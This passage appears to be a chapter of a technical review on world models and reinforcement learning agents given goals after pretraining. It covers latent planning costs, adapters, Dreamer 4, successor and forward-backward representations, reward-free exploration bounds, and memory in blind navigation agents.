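*LeWorldModel* (2026) does without a borrowed encoder. As Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, describe it, the encoder and predictor train together on reward-free recordings from the environment itself, with the loss

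‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent. The second pushes a batch of latents, Z, towards a bell-shaped distribution to prevent collapse.

Gao and Xu list average success rates of 85.8% for LeWorldModel and 84.8% for DINO-WM over four simulated tasks. LeWorldModel did much better on Push-T (96% compared with 74%), while DINO-WM did better on a three-dimensional task with a cube (86% compared with 74%). Zhou and colleagues measured 90% for DINO-WM on Push-T, so the test conditions evidently affect the scores. Neither encoder had a goal during training, so the comparison can help show where a goal-free encoder should get its data, but not whether an early goal would have improved it.

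### A short distance and a long way round

The cost C measures how closely a predicted state resembles the goal, which may have little to do with how hard the goal is to reach from that state. Suppose a ball is one unit to the left of a wall, the goal is directly opposite, one unit to the right, and the only doorway is ten units further along the wall. Suppose also that the latent consists of the ball's exact coordinates, so the encoder has lost no information about its position.

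The ball starts at a squared distance of 2² = 4 from the goal. Moving it against the wall lowers this to 1. Moving it to the doorway raises it to 101, even though every route to the goal passes through the doorway. The shortest route is about 20.1 units long, and the squared distance drops below 1 only in the last unit. A planner that minimizes squared distance and looks ten units ahead will therefore leave the ball against the wall.

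The planner would work far better if it minimized the length of the remaining route. Every step towards the doorway would shorten that route, so the planner would need to look only one step ahead. The route's length is a value function with its sign reversed, and it depends on the goal as well as the position of the doorway. Training on prediction alone puts little pressure on an encoder to arrange its latents so that distances between them match route lengths.

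Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, found the same problem with real encoders. They rendered images of a ball at every permitted position in two environments, a pair of rooms called DotWall and a U-shaped maze. They encoded the images with DINOv2 and with I-JEPA, a JEPA for still images, then measured the distance from each image's latent to the goal's. The simulator rendered every image, so prediction errors couldn't affect the result. Close to the goal, latent distance was often a useful guide. Farther away, it could be misleadingly small for positions just across the wall from the goal.

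Engineers can respond by changing the cost or how the planner uses it, which leaves every network unchanged. They can also add an adapter, a small trained module that transforms the frozen latents, or change the encoder. Only changing the encoder can restore a detail that the latents have lost, such as the key on the table.

### A perfect simulator with the same problem

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far away a goal can be before latent distance stops guiding a planner. They used sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks and trained predictors on top of five frozen encoders, including DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1.

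Their basic test starts at some point in an expert demonstration. The world model predicts K steps ahead for the expert's next actions and for 100 random sequences. The target is the image from L steps later in the demonstration, and each sequence receives the score

J = min over k ≤ K of [1 − cos(ẑₜ₊ₖ, zₜ₊ₗ)]

A low score means the predicted latents came close to the target's latent at some point. Alrasheed and colleagues count the ranking as reliable if, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's. With predictions five steps long, the ranking was reliable for targets up to five or ten steps away, depending on the encoder, but the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks.

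Making the predictor 81 times larger improved its predictions but did not extend this range. With V-JEPA 2.1, training the predictor to continue from its own predictions for five steps, instead of predicting only one, extended the range from five steps to ten. Longer training sequences did not extend it further. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the robot version of V-JEPA 2 on real robot-arm recordings that differed from its training data. The model favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps.

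They then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and scored actions by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The planner still looked only five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model achieved 40% at twenty steps, so a better encoder or predictor could have improved on that very little. A failure to reach a distant goal therefore doesn't prove that the representation lacks something.

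A detour like the one around the wall may be one cause, but latent distance to the target fell almost steadily in the expert demonstrations. The larger difficulty seems to be that when the target lies far beyond the predicted steps, good and bad action sequences receive similar scores, so the planner can't use them to choose a sequence that begins a successful route.

The most effective remedies changed how the planner used the model. For distant goals, following a single plan without feedback succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning from new images raised this to 30%, and predicting all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. Giving the planner nearby subgoals raised it to 76%, but the subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, so they gave the planner extra information about how to reach the goal, much like the intermediate pictures in V-JEPA 2's robot tests.

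A policy trained for the tasks can supply similar guidance. Alrasheed and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a network that chooses robot actions from images and instructions. On its own, the fine-tuned policy succeeded 65% of the time. When it proposed eight possible actions and the world model chose among them, success rose to 77%. The policy had learned which general direction leads to the goal, so the world model only had to compare the actions' near-term outcomes.

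### Teaching frozen latents a new distance

Mylonas and Spyropoulos tried to correct the cost itself. They kept I-JEPA and its predictor frozen and trained a small adapter A, which transforms the predicted latent and the goal latent before the planner compares them. The old and new costs are

c(z, z_g) = mean of (z − z_g)²

c_A(z, z_g) = mean of (A(z) − A(z_g))²

The predictor still receives the original latents, so the adapter changes only the cost. At first A leaves every latent unchanged, so the planner behaves exactly as before.

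Training uses the fact that the old cost works near the goal. The planner begins with starting positions close to each goal and records its attempts. In a successful attempt, later observations are usually closer to completing the task than earlier ones. If e is an earlier observation and l a later one, the adapter trains on the loss

max{0, m + c_A(l, g) − c_A(e, g)}

where g is the goal and m is a margin. The loss is zero once the later observation costs less than the earlier one by at least m. Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed loops from the routes and also extracted some comparisons from failed attempts, according to how close they came to successful routes. They then widened the area of starting positions and repeated the process, using the improved cost to reach the goal from farther away. The adapter never received the true length of a route.

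They tested the old and new costs from the same 50 starts, with goals that the adapter had not seen in training. The new cost raised the success rate from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in the maze. When the ball and goal were in different rooms of DotWall, the old cost succeeded in 6 of 25 cases and the new one in 24. The frozen latents must therefore have contained nearly everything the planner needed. An engineer who saw only the 54% success rate in DotWall might have retrained the encoder unnecessarily.

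In DotWall, the correction took 6,121 practice attempts and a signal showing whether each one had succeeded. The adapter worked for new goals, so engineers could use the same training for many of them. It may also work when the rooms change. In 16 cases with the wall and doorway in new places, agreement between the planning cost and the true order of route lengths rose from 71.9% to 85.8%, although this test involved no planning. To judge whether the correction took little enough training to meet the standard of the repair claim, we would also need to know how an encoder trained with goals from the start performs after the same number of attempts.

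### Actions that the predictor encodes in its own way

Even with a good cost function, a planner can fail because its predictor gets the effects of actions wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ATM* that average prediction error may not reveal this problem. They test how well a probe can identify an action from the latent states before and after it.

One probe trains on real transitions, where the encoder produces both latents. Another trains on predicted transitions, where the predictor produces the second latent. Testing each probe on both types gives four errors:

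D(i, j) = average of ‖hᵢ(ξ) − a‖² over transitions of type j

Here hᵢ is the probe trained on type i, ξ contains the two latents and the difference between them, and a is the true action.

Suppose that pushing a block harder changes the seventh number in the encoder's latent for the resulting image. The predictor receives the strength of the push as an input and might also copy it into the ninetieth number, where the encoder never records it. A probe trained on predicted transitions could read the ninetieth number and appear very accurate, but it would fail on real transitions. The goal latent comes from the encoder, so the planner would be comparing latents that record actions in different ways.

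Chen and colleagues tested models on navigation, Push-T and a three-dimensional cube task. The error on real transitions was a much better guide to planning success than prediction loss. They also trained versions of LeWorldModel with an extra loss that made actions easier to identify from either real or predicted transitions, and the two changes had different effects on planning. Using their measurements, they could pick the better of two models 98.81% of the time when the success rates differed by more than 5%.

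Adding that loss changes the encoder before any goal arrives and without using reward. It also has the same weakness as TaskSense, because the information that reveals the agent's actions may not be the information a later goal requires.

### Compressing frozen features around the robot's body

DINO-WM's predictor has to model everything in its large latents, including textures, lighting and background details that rarely affect control. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TC-WM, a task-centric world model that gives the predictor less to model by using a linear adapter to compress the frozen visual features into a smaller latent. The predictor works with these adapted latents, whereas the adapter of Mylonas and Spyropoulos affected only the cost function.

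The name is slightly misleading, because training uses no task or reward. It is guided by the state of the robot's body, such as the positions of its joints and gripper. Part of the latent has to match the current body state, and the latents as a whole have to predict the next one. A decoder also has to recover the original visual features from the latent. Fu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data and with nearly perfect training, the matched part recovers the physical state up to a linear transformation and a shift.

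An object helps to predict the body state if it affects the arm's movement, as a block does when the gripper closes on it. But a block's colour has no effect on the arm, so only the decoder's loss trains the adapter to keep it. A robot told to fetch the red block would depend on how much colour information remained after compression. Fu and colleagues report more precise control than earlier methods across a range of tasks, with the largest gains in Robomimic, where the arm has to handle objects and the actions are more complex.

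### Frozen features compared with features learned from scratch

Good general features have not always helped. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) compared frozen vision networks with encoders trained from scratch alongside the rest of the agent. The comparison used DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, this time with reward, on ten control tasks. The frozen networks included DINOv2 and R3M, and a trainable linear layer connected each of them to the agent.

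Agents that learned their encoders from scratch usually needed no more data than agents with frozen, pretrained ones, and often needed less. They also did better most of the time when colours, sizes or objects changed after training. Their world models were generally more accurate, and their errors in predicting reward grew more slowly as they predicted further ahead. The result also held for encoders that Schneider and colleagues had pretrained on images from the tasks themselves, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain it.

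Differences in training may explain the apparent contradiction with DINO-WM's success using the same vision network. Zhou and colleagues' agents had a fixed set of recordings and no reward, while Schneider and colleagues' agents had reward and three to five million steps of experience. An encoder that can learn from the task has an advantage when feedback is plentiful, but this is not a general rule, since a frozen JEPA encoder matched end-to-end reward training on the jet engine.

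The NeurIPS experiment also didn't include an agent that fine-tuned a pretrained vision network on the task, so it can't separate the effect of adding the goal late from the effect of freezing the network.

### Dreamer 4 and the task it cannot read

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, moved the Dreamer family towards model-first training. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without ever trying an action in the game during training. Its training has three phases:

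1. An encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct video frames from partly hidden images. Hafner and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a transformer to predict future latents from past latents and actions.
2. They give the transformer extra inputs that identify one of 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, and fine-tune it to predict the players' actions and rewards as well.
3. They freeze the transformer and improve the policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which now supplies the predicted rewards.

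The goal never changes Dreamer 4's encoder, but it can change the world model in the second phase. A transformer represents its inputs as vectors called tokens, and its attention layers pass information between them. Dreamer 4 uses a mask to block some of these connections, so the tokens that carry the task receive information from the image and action tokens but pass none to other tokens. Given the same past frames and actions, the world model therefore makes the same prediction whether the task is to collect wood or to mine iron.

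Hafner and colleagues consider this restriction crucial. In the recordings, people who try to collect wood usually get some. A model given the task might therefore learn to predict wood from the task alone, even when nobody chops a tree. A policy trained inside that model could then collect imaginary wood by standing still. For a similar reason, Hafner and colleagues trained the video predictions on randomly chosen stretches of play rather than stretches selected because a player had completed a task.

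Although the mask keeps the transformer's video predictions from depending directly on the current task, learning the tasks can still change how it represents the game. In the second phase, the task tokens use information from the image tokens to predict actions and rewards, so gradients from those predictions can change the weights that process the images. Hafner and colleagues kept training on video prediction at the same time to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

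Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. An agent based on Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Part of Dreamer 4's advantage came from reinforcement learning, but even agents that only imitated the players did better when they started from the world model than from Gemma 3 or from scratch.

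The comparison with training from scratch supports Patel's view that a goal-free start can be useful. It is less clear evidence on whether it matters when goals are introduced, because the agent trained from scratch learned only from stretches of play relevant to the tasks, while the world model had seen all the recordings. Hafner and colleagues also did not train a version with the tasks present from the beginning. Fine-tuning the whole transformer in the third phase, instead of freezing it, brought only small further gains.

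In *CausalDreamer* (2026), Jha, Lukas and colleagues tested whether reward could improve the latents of a similar model after its encoder had been fixed. They added an adapter that splits the information in each latent into four groups, according to whether the agent's actions should affect it and whether it should help predict reward. They trained the adapter partly on reward, then fine-tuned the world model to predict the new latents. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the average score over ten familiar tasks rose from 0.175 to 0.199. With changed backgrounds, objects or mazes, it rose from 0.246 to 0.307.

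Because some of the improvement could come from the extra training itself, Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model for the same number of steps without the adapter. The adapted model scored higher than this control at catching a ball in a cup (0.172 versus 0.089) but lower in one of the mazes (0.569 versus 0.721). In four entirely new environments, neither the original model nor the adapted one did meaningfully better than random actions.

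## Agents prepared for any reward before one is given

DINO-WM took 53 seconds to make a plan because it began searching for actions only when it received the goal image. An agent can do much of this work beforehand by learning what many policies lead to and storing the results in a form that makes a new reward easy to evaluate. Such an agent trains without the reward it will eventually pursue, but its engineers still have to decide what kinds of reward it should be ready for.

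### Successor features

Suppose a robot picks fruit in a garden. Two numbers describe each state it enters, the apples and the berries it has just picked, and together they form a feature vector φ(s). The robot's owner can express many goals by giving each kind of fruit a weight:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s)

The successor features of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that the robot can expect if it starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the policy:

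ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the policy's value is

Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a)

The robot can learn ψ by temporal-difference learning, with fruit counts in place of reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) developed the method from the older successor representation, which describes a state by the states that tend to follow it.

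Say the robot has learned two policies. Policy A mostly visits the apple trees and has ψ = (4, 1), while policy B prefers the bushes and has ψ = (1, 3). The owner now announces that a berry is worth twice as much as an apple, so w = (1, 2):

value of A = 1×4 + 2×1 = 6

value of B = 1×1 + 2×3 = 7

The robot chooses B without picking any more fruit. It would switch to A if an apple were worth more than two-thirds of a berry. But it can only compare policies it has learned, so it could not use this calculation to discover a new policy with ψ = (3, 3), which would be worth 9.

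Generalised policy improvement partly solves this problem. In each state, the robot uses ψ to estimate the value of every action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that, from any state, this does at least as well as the best stored policy. It can do better, because the robot can follow B until the nearest bushes are empty and then behave like A.

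The choice of features limits which goals the owner can set. If φ counts ripe and unripe apples together, no weights can reward picking only the ripe ones. This resembles the frozen encoder that gives the same latent to a table with or without a key, except that here the engineers chose what to leave out.

A reward that the features express only approximately may still be usable, and *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves some guarantees for such cases. If w·φ differs from the true reward by at most e at each step, the calculated value of a policy is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ). With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error could be as large as 1, which equals the difference between A and B in the garden.

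Engineers usually choose features with goals in mind. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) notes that features often represent things the agent cares about. In the setting of *Composing Entropic Policies*, the agent observes the rewards of all its training tasks. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that if engineers know how likely each future task is, they should optimise the features for that mixture of tasks. An agent with successor features can therefore be given its specific goal late, but someone has already chosen the family of goals.

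### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a way for the agent to learn the features itself. It starts from the successor measure M, which gives the discounted number of future visits to each state s′:

M(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s, a, π)

If a robot walks into the kitchen and stays there, M for the kitchen is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 when γ = 0.9. Multiplying each state's entry by its reward and summing gives the policy's value for any reward. But with 1,000 states and five actions, the table has five million entries for a single policy.

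A forward-backward representation compresses the table into two networks, F and B, which each output d numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)

F summarises where an action leads, B describes a state as a destination, and ρ is how often each state occurs in the training data. The vector z, also d numbers long, identifies both a policy and the rewards that the policy is meant to maximise. When a reward r arrives, the agent computes

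z = average of B(s)·r(s) over a sample of states

and then acts according to

π(s) = the action a with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz

This product is the estimated value of the action, so the agent needs no further training or planning. To reach a particular state g, it can use z = B(g).

F and B learn from recorded transitions and randomly chosen values of z, using the loss

E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s⁺) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)ᵀB̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)]

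Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that policy z would take there, and s⁺ is an unrelated state from the data. The bars mark copies that the gradient doesn't change. The first term moves the forecast of visits to s⁺ toward the discounted forecast made one step later, and the second raises the forecast of visits to s′.

The loss contains no reward, but each z corresponds to some reward, and the agent learns a policy for that reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free". The agent is trained on goals throughout, before anyone specifies which goal it will eventually have.

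Touati and Ollivier proved that perfect training yields an optimal policy for any reward. In practice, the size of d limits how close an agent can get to an optimal policy. In an environment with 1,000 states, a reward function consists of 1,000 numbers. If d = 50, the formula for z reduces these to 50, so infinitely many rewards produce the same z and the agent follows the same policy for all of them. This may do little harm if the rewards differ only in which of two neighbouring floor tiles is rewarded, but if the formula discards a difference that matters, the agent cannot recover it.

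*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward agents have outperformed agents with successor features across a wider range of settings, but perform worse when the data are scarce and repetitive. A variant in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) simplifies training by learning F and B from the actions recorded in the data, then deriving new policies from the result. These methods still cannot optimize some objectives because those objectives are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives an example in which the best policy acts uniformly at random and the standard method may not find it.

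### Meta Motivo

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated human body. Its system, Meta Motivo, receives 358 numbers describing the body's pose and movement and outputs 69 numbers to control the joints, 30 times a second. *OMG* (2026) describes another humanoid system, BFM-Zero, that uses the same kind of representation.

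An agent controlling such an unstable body seldom learns anything useful from unguided exploration, so Tirinzoni and colleagues added 8,902 motion-capture recordings of people, about 29 hours in total, with no rewards or actions. Averaging B over the states in a recording gives a z for that movement. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recorded states from those that Meta Motivo reaches with the same z, and training favours policies whose states it can't distinguish from the recorded ones. The agent was trained in the simulator for 30 million steps.

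Tirinzoni and colleagues then tested it on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 new recordings to imitate, without further training. The table compares two versions, a base one with 25 million parameters and a larger one with 288 million, to the best agents trained separately for each task.

| Test | Base version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 61% | 72% |
| Success at reaching a pose | 48% | 67% |
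| Success at imitating new recordings | 88% | 89% |

The specialists in the first two tests used TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored higher partly because Tirinzoni and colleagues took the best of five TD3 runs for each task but averaged five runs of Meta Motivo's base version. The specialists also needed far more experience. Training one agent for each of the 45 rewards, at 30 million steps per agent, takes 1.35 billion steps.

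Fifty human evaluators also compared videos of TD3 and Meta Motivo. On the reward tasks, they judged that the two succeeded about equally often, although TD3 had earned more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of these comparisons and TD3 in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, so an agent that learns from the reward alone can adopt strange movements that increase its score. The recordings gave Meta Motivo a preference for human-like movement, which the rewards had left out, and this preference was a kind of early goal.

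An agent can also wait until it is given a reward and then plan. A planner with a perfect copy of the simulator earned 17.8% more reward than Meta Motivo's base version, but took at least 30 minutes per 300-step episode. Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds, including the time to compute z.

These results show that an agent can perform many tasks reasonably well without training on any of them, but not why it performs worse than the specialists. The limited size of z, the bias towards human movement and the lack of practice on the final reward could all contribute. Fine-tuning Meta Motivo on each reward would show how much of the gap further training can close, but it couldn't add everything. The system struggles with movements unlike those in the recordings, such as moving on the ground, and it observes only its own body, so rewarding it for picking up a key would achieve little.

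### Changing the reward inside a world model

Engineers can also build a world model with a fixed place for the reward function. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, modified DreamerV3 in this way. DreamerV3 predicts reward directly from its latent state. The modified model first predicts a few named properties, called symbols, and then calculates the reward from those alone:

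p(r | latent) = Σ p(r | symbols)·p(symbols | latent)

where the sum runs over all possible values of the symbols. In a grid of rooms, the symbols are the agent's coordinates x and y. If the goal is to reach square (7, 2), the probability of reward is the predicted probability that x = 7 times the predicted probability that y = 2. Replacing 7 and 2 with other coordinates gives the model a new goal, and the encoder and dynamics stay the same.

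Tamassia and colleagues trained models in five environments: two flat grids, two three-dimensional versions and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The symbols don't have to describe the whole state. In Sokoban they cover only the positions of the boxes, and the ordinary latent represents the agent. Some models were trained with the correct symbols for every state or for a selection of states. Another had to learn the symbols from the ordinary training signals alone.

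They then moved the goal, for example from the top-right room to the bottom-left. Without further training, versions with full symbol labels succeeded in 75.6% of test episodes by using tree search in the learned model, and versions with partial labels succeeded in 69.6%. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in only 79.3%, so most of the failures came from the limits of the search rather than errors in the model. Both labelled versions failed the hardest tasks in the larger three-dimensional environment.

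In another test, Tamassia and colleagues trained a new policy entirely inside the world model. Agents with fully labelled symbols adapted almost immediately in all five environments. DreamerV3 had to learn a new reward predictor from its old recordings, which the researchers relabelled with the new reward. It failed in every environment when its world model was frozen, and succeeded only in the smallest grid when the whole model could be retrained.

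This is one of the few experiments to add a goal late both with and without freezing the world model, and unfreezing it helped very little. The models without symbol labels also relied on relabelled recordings, yet they adapted in four of the five environments, so the recordings were not the only problem. The structure of the reward predictor evidently helped even without those labels. But each result comes from only three training runs, and the experiment did not include a DreamerV3 agent trained on the new goal from the start.

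The symbols limit the model's goals much as φ limits the fruit-picking robot's. If the vocabulary contains only coordinates, engineers can move the target anywhere but can't ask the agent to face north. The latent may still encode the agent's direction, since the agent needs this to move, but engineers can't connect a reward to it without training something new.

### How much extra experience an unknown reward requires

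The studies so far measured what particular agents did with a late reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues proved how much more exploration any agent might need when the reward comes late. Their agent first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to compute a good policy using only what it recorded while exploring.

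The environment has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. The policy's expected total reward may fall short of the best possible by at most ε. If the agent knows the reward in advance, the number of episodes it needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, is

SAH²/ε²

If it has to be ready for every possible reward, it needs at least

S²AH²/ε²

which is S times as many. Jin and colleagues also gave an algorithm that needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, which matches this lower limit except in its dependence on H. The algorithm invents a reward for reaching each state in turn, learns policies that collect it, and then uses those policies to gather data. So even this reward-free agent pursues goals while it explores.

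An example shows where the factor S comes from. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of 100 floors, all equally likely, and the robot records 10,000 rides. If a goal chosen beforehand gives a reward of 1 on 50 of the floors, the robot's estimate of the average reward will typically be wrong by about 0.004. Suppose instead that someone inspects the recordings first and then rewards only the floors that came up more often than expected. The errors on those floors all have the same sign, so they add up, and the estimate is wrong by about 0.04. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing this one tenfold takes 100 times as many rides, a factor equal to the number of floors.

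The agent needs extra data because it must prepare for every possible reward at once, including rewards designed to exploit its errors. Jin and colleagues left open whether it would still need that data if the reward were fixed beforehand but hidden. Later work showed that it would not. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied agents that explore first and then solve a given set of tasks, and *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reached the minimum data requirement for small ε. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, extended this result to larger ε and proved a matching lower bound for arbitrary rewards. The table gives the main terms when transition probabilities may change from one step of an episode to the next, which increases the data needed by a factor of H.

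| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH³/ε² |
| A hidden reward from a small set fixed in advance | SAH³/ε², for small enough ε |
| Any reward | S²AH³/ε² |

The first two rows show that, in the worst case, an agent that receives a reward after exploring needs no more episodes than one that had it from the start, provided that the reward comes from a small set fixed in advance and ε is small enough for the algorithm used. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term dominates in the 2023 result only when ε is below about 1 in 64 billion. For Ridel and Cohen's algorithm, the threshold is about 1 in 1,000.

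In environments easier than the worst case, knowing the reward can still greatly reduce exploration. For example, a robot that knows its socket is in the kitchen can ignore the attic. These worst-case bounds don't show how much exploration that saves.

The gap can also disappear when the agent starts with suitable features. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of d known features of each state and action. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, gave an algorithm that prepares for any such reward in about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. They also proved that even a known reward can require d²H²/ε² episodes, so the dependence on d is the same in both cases. This is consistent with the extra factor of S for an ordinary table of states. Such a table is a special case with d = SA, and learning to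 act well for a known reward requires fewer episodes there than in the hardest linear environments of that size.

*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves an exponential separation between ordinary and reward-free learning under the slightly weaker assumption that only the values of actions under the best policy are weighted sums of the features. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) states that the number of reward-free episodes can grow exponentially with H in this setting, but describes the result as too pessimistic for linear Markov decision processes.

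All these bounds are on the number of exploration episodes. The agent can tell the states apart or has the right features from the start, so it can't lose a detail such as the key on the table by encoding it badly. A neural network also has to learn its representation, which may be harder or easier when the reward comes late.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

Exploration theory shows that an agent with a good enough model of its environment can use it to pursue many different rewards. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, conversely, if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment.

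The theorem has four premises:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes them fully. The next state depends only on the present state and action, with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent follows a deterministic policy, which chooses an action according to the goal and what has happened so far.
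- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually, or to reach it at the next step.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability that any policy could achieve. Richens and colleagues call this a regret bound.

If P is the true probability of some transition, anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

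√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An agent's policy can reveal a probability. Suppose a door sticks 30% of the time, and the agent can meet its goal in either of two ways: turn left first and have the door stick at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and have it stick more than k times. A capable agent turns right when k is 10 and left when k is 50. Its choice changes at around k = 30, so an observer can infer the probability from the agent's choices even if it has no separate module recognizable as a world model.

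With δ = 0.1, the estimate for this door is within about 0.07 of the true value for goals of up to 101 subgoals, and within about 0.02 for goals of up to 1,001. The estimate can be much less informative for rare events. If one push in 1,000 jams the door until the robot fetches a tool to free it, the error bound for 101 subgoals is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of a jam. An agent could therefore satisfy the regret bound without having learned that the door can jam.

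Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which broke the fourth premise. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information, though the estimates are worse for random policies.

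The theorem depends on the agent having a range of goals, much as Park's networks built similar maps only when they trained on several tasks. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The theorem also implies little about an agent with one narrow goal. A robot that only looks for food can confuse the kitchen with the pantry and still find food every time, as value equivalence allows.

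Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must learn a model of the world. LeCun and Sutton could both accept this, since both include a predictive model in their designs. The theorem doesn't prove that an agent uses the model to plan, or that a probe could find it in the activations. It also doesn't show when the agent should learn its goals, because the procedure for recovering the model uses only the finished policy. If one agent learned to predict first and another pursued goals from the beginning, but both ended up with the same policy, the procedure would recover the same model from each.

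## What a goal does to memory and attention

Most of the evidence so far concerns perception. An agent also has to carry part of its past forward and decide which of the things it has seen or stored deserve processing now. A goal can affect this in two ways. Write the agent's internal state as

m = f_θ(h, g)

where h is everything the agent has observed and done, g is its present goal and θ stands for its weights. Training on a goal changes θ, and that change remains when the agent is given something else to do. Giving the agent a new goal changes g, and its internal state can then reorganise at once while θ stays the same. LeCun's configurator is meant to work at this later moment, while Dreamer 4's attention mask prevents such a change in its video predictions. A goal that arrives late can reorganise only what the weights have allowed the agent to keep.

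### Blind agents that learned a map

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses. Each agent received the coordinates of a target and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it earned reward for approaching the target and for stopping there. It had no sensor for walls and could infer them only from steps that failed to move it as expected. Its memory was a recurrent network with a state of 3,072 numbers, and nothing in the network's design favoured building a map.

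After about two billion steps of training, the agents reached the target in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. Their path efficiency, which compares the shortest route with the route taken and counts failures as zero, averaged 62.9%, compared with 46% for a hand-written rule that follows walls and uses an oracle to decide whether to turn left or right.

Wijmans and colleagues tested how far back the memory reached by rebuilding it from only the most recent observations. The agents almost always failed with a single observation, and their performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels about 89 metres. The exact figure is uncertain because these agents had not trained with a shortened memory. But other agents, trained with a fixed memory limit, also did better when the limit was longer, and the longest limit tried, 256 steps, did not match unlimited memory.

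In the next experiment, a second agent inherited the first one's final memory and started again from the same place. The second agent had learned to use such memories, but its training could not influence what the first agent stored. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, up from 62.9%. A second agent with an empty memory scored about 72%, partly because the test excluded episodes in which the first agent had failed, so the inherited memory accounted for only about 13 points of the rise. It was just as useful for the journey back from the target to the start.

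The second agent sometimes crossed floor that the first had never visited. When the first agent's route had been inefficient, the second agent stayed an average of 0.32 metres from that route, little more than one step, so most of the gain apparently came from skipping detours. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's route. The predicted and true free space overlapped by an average of 32.5%.

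### Forgotten detours

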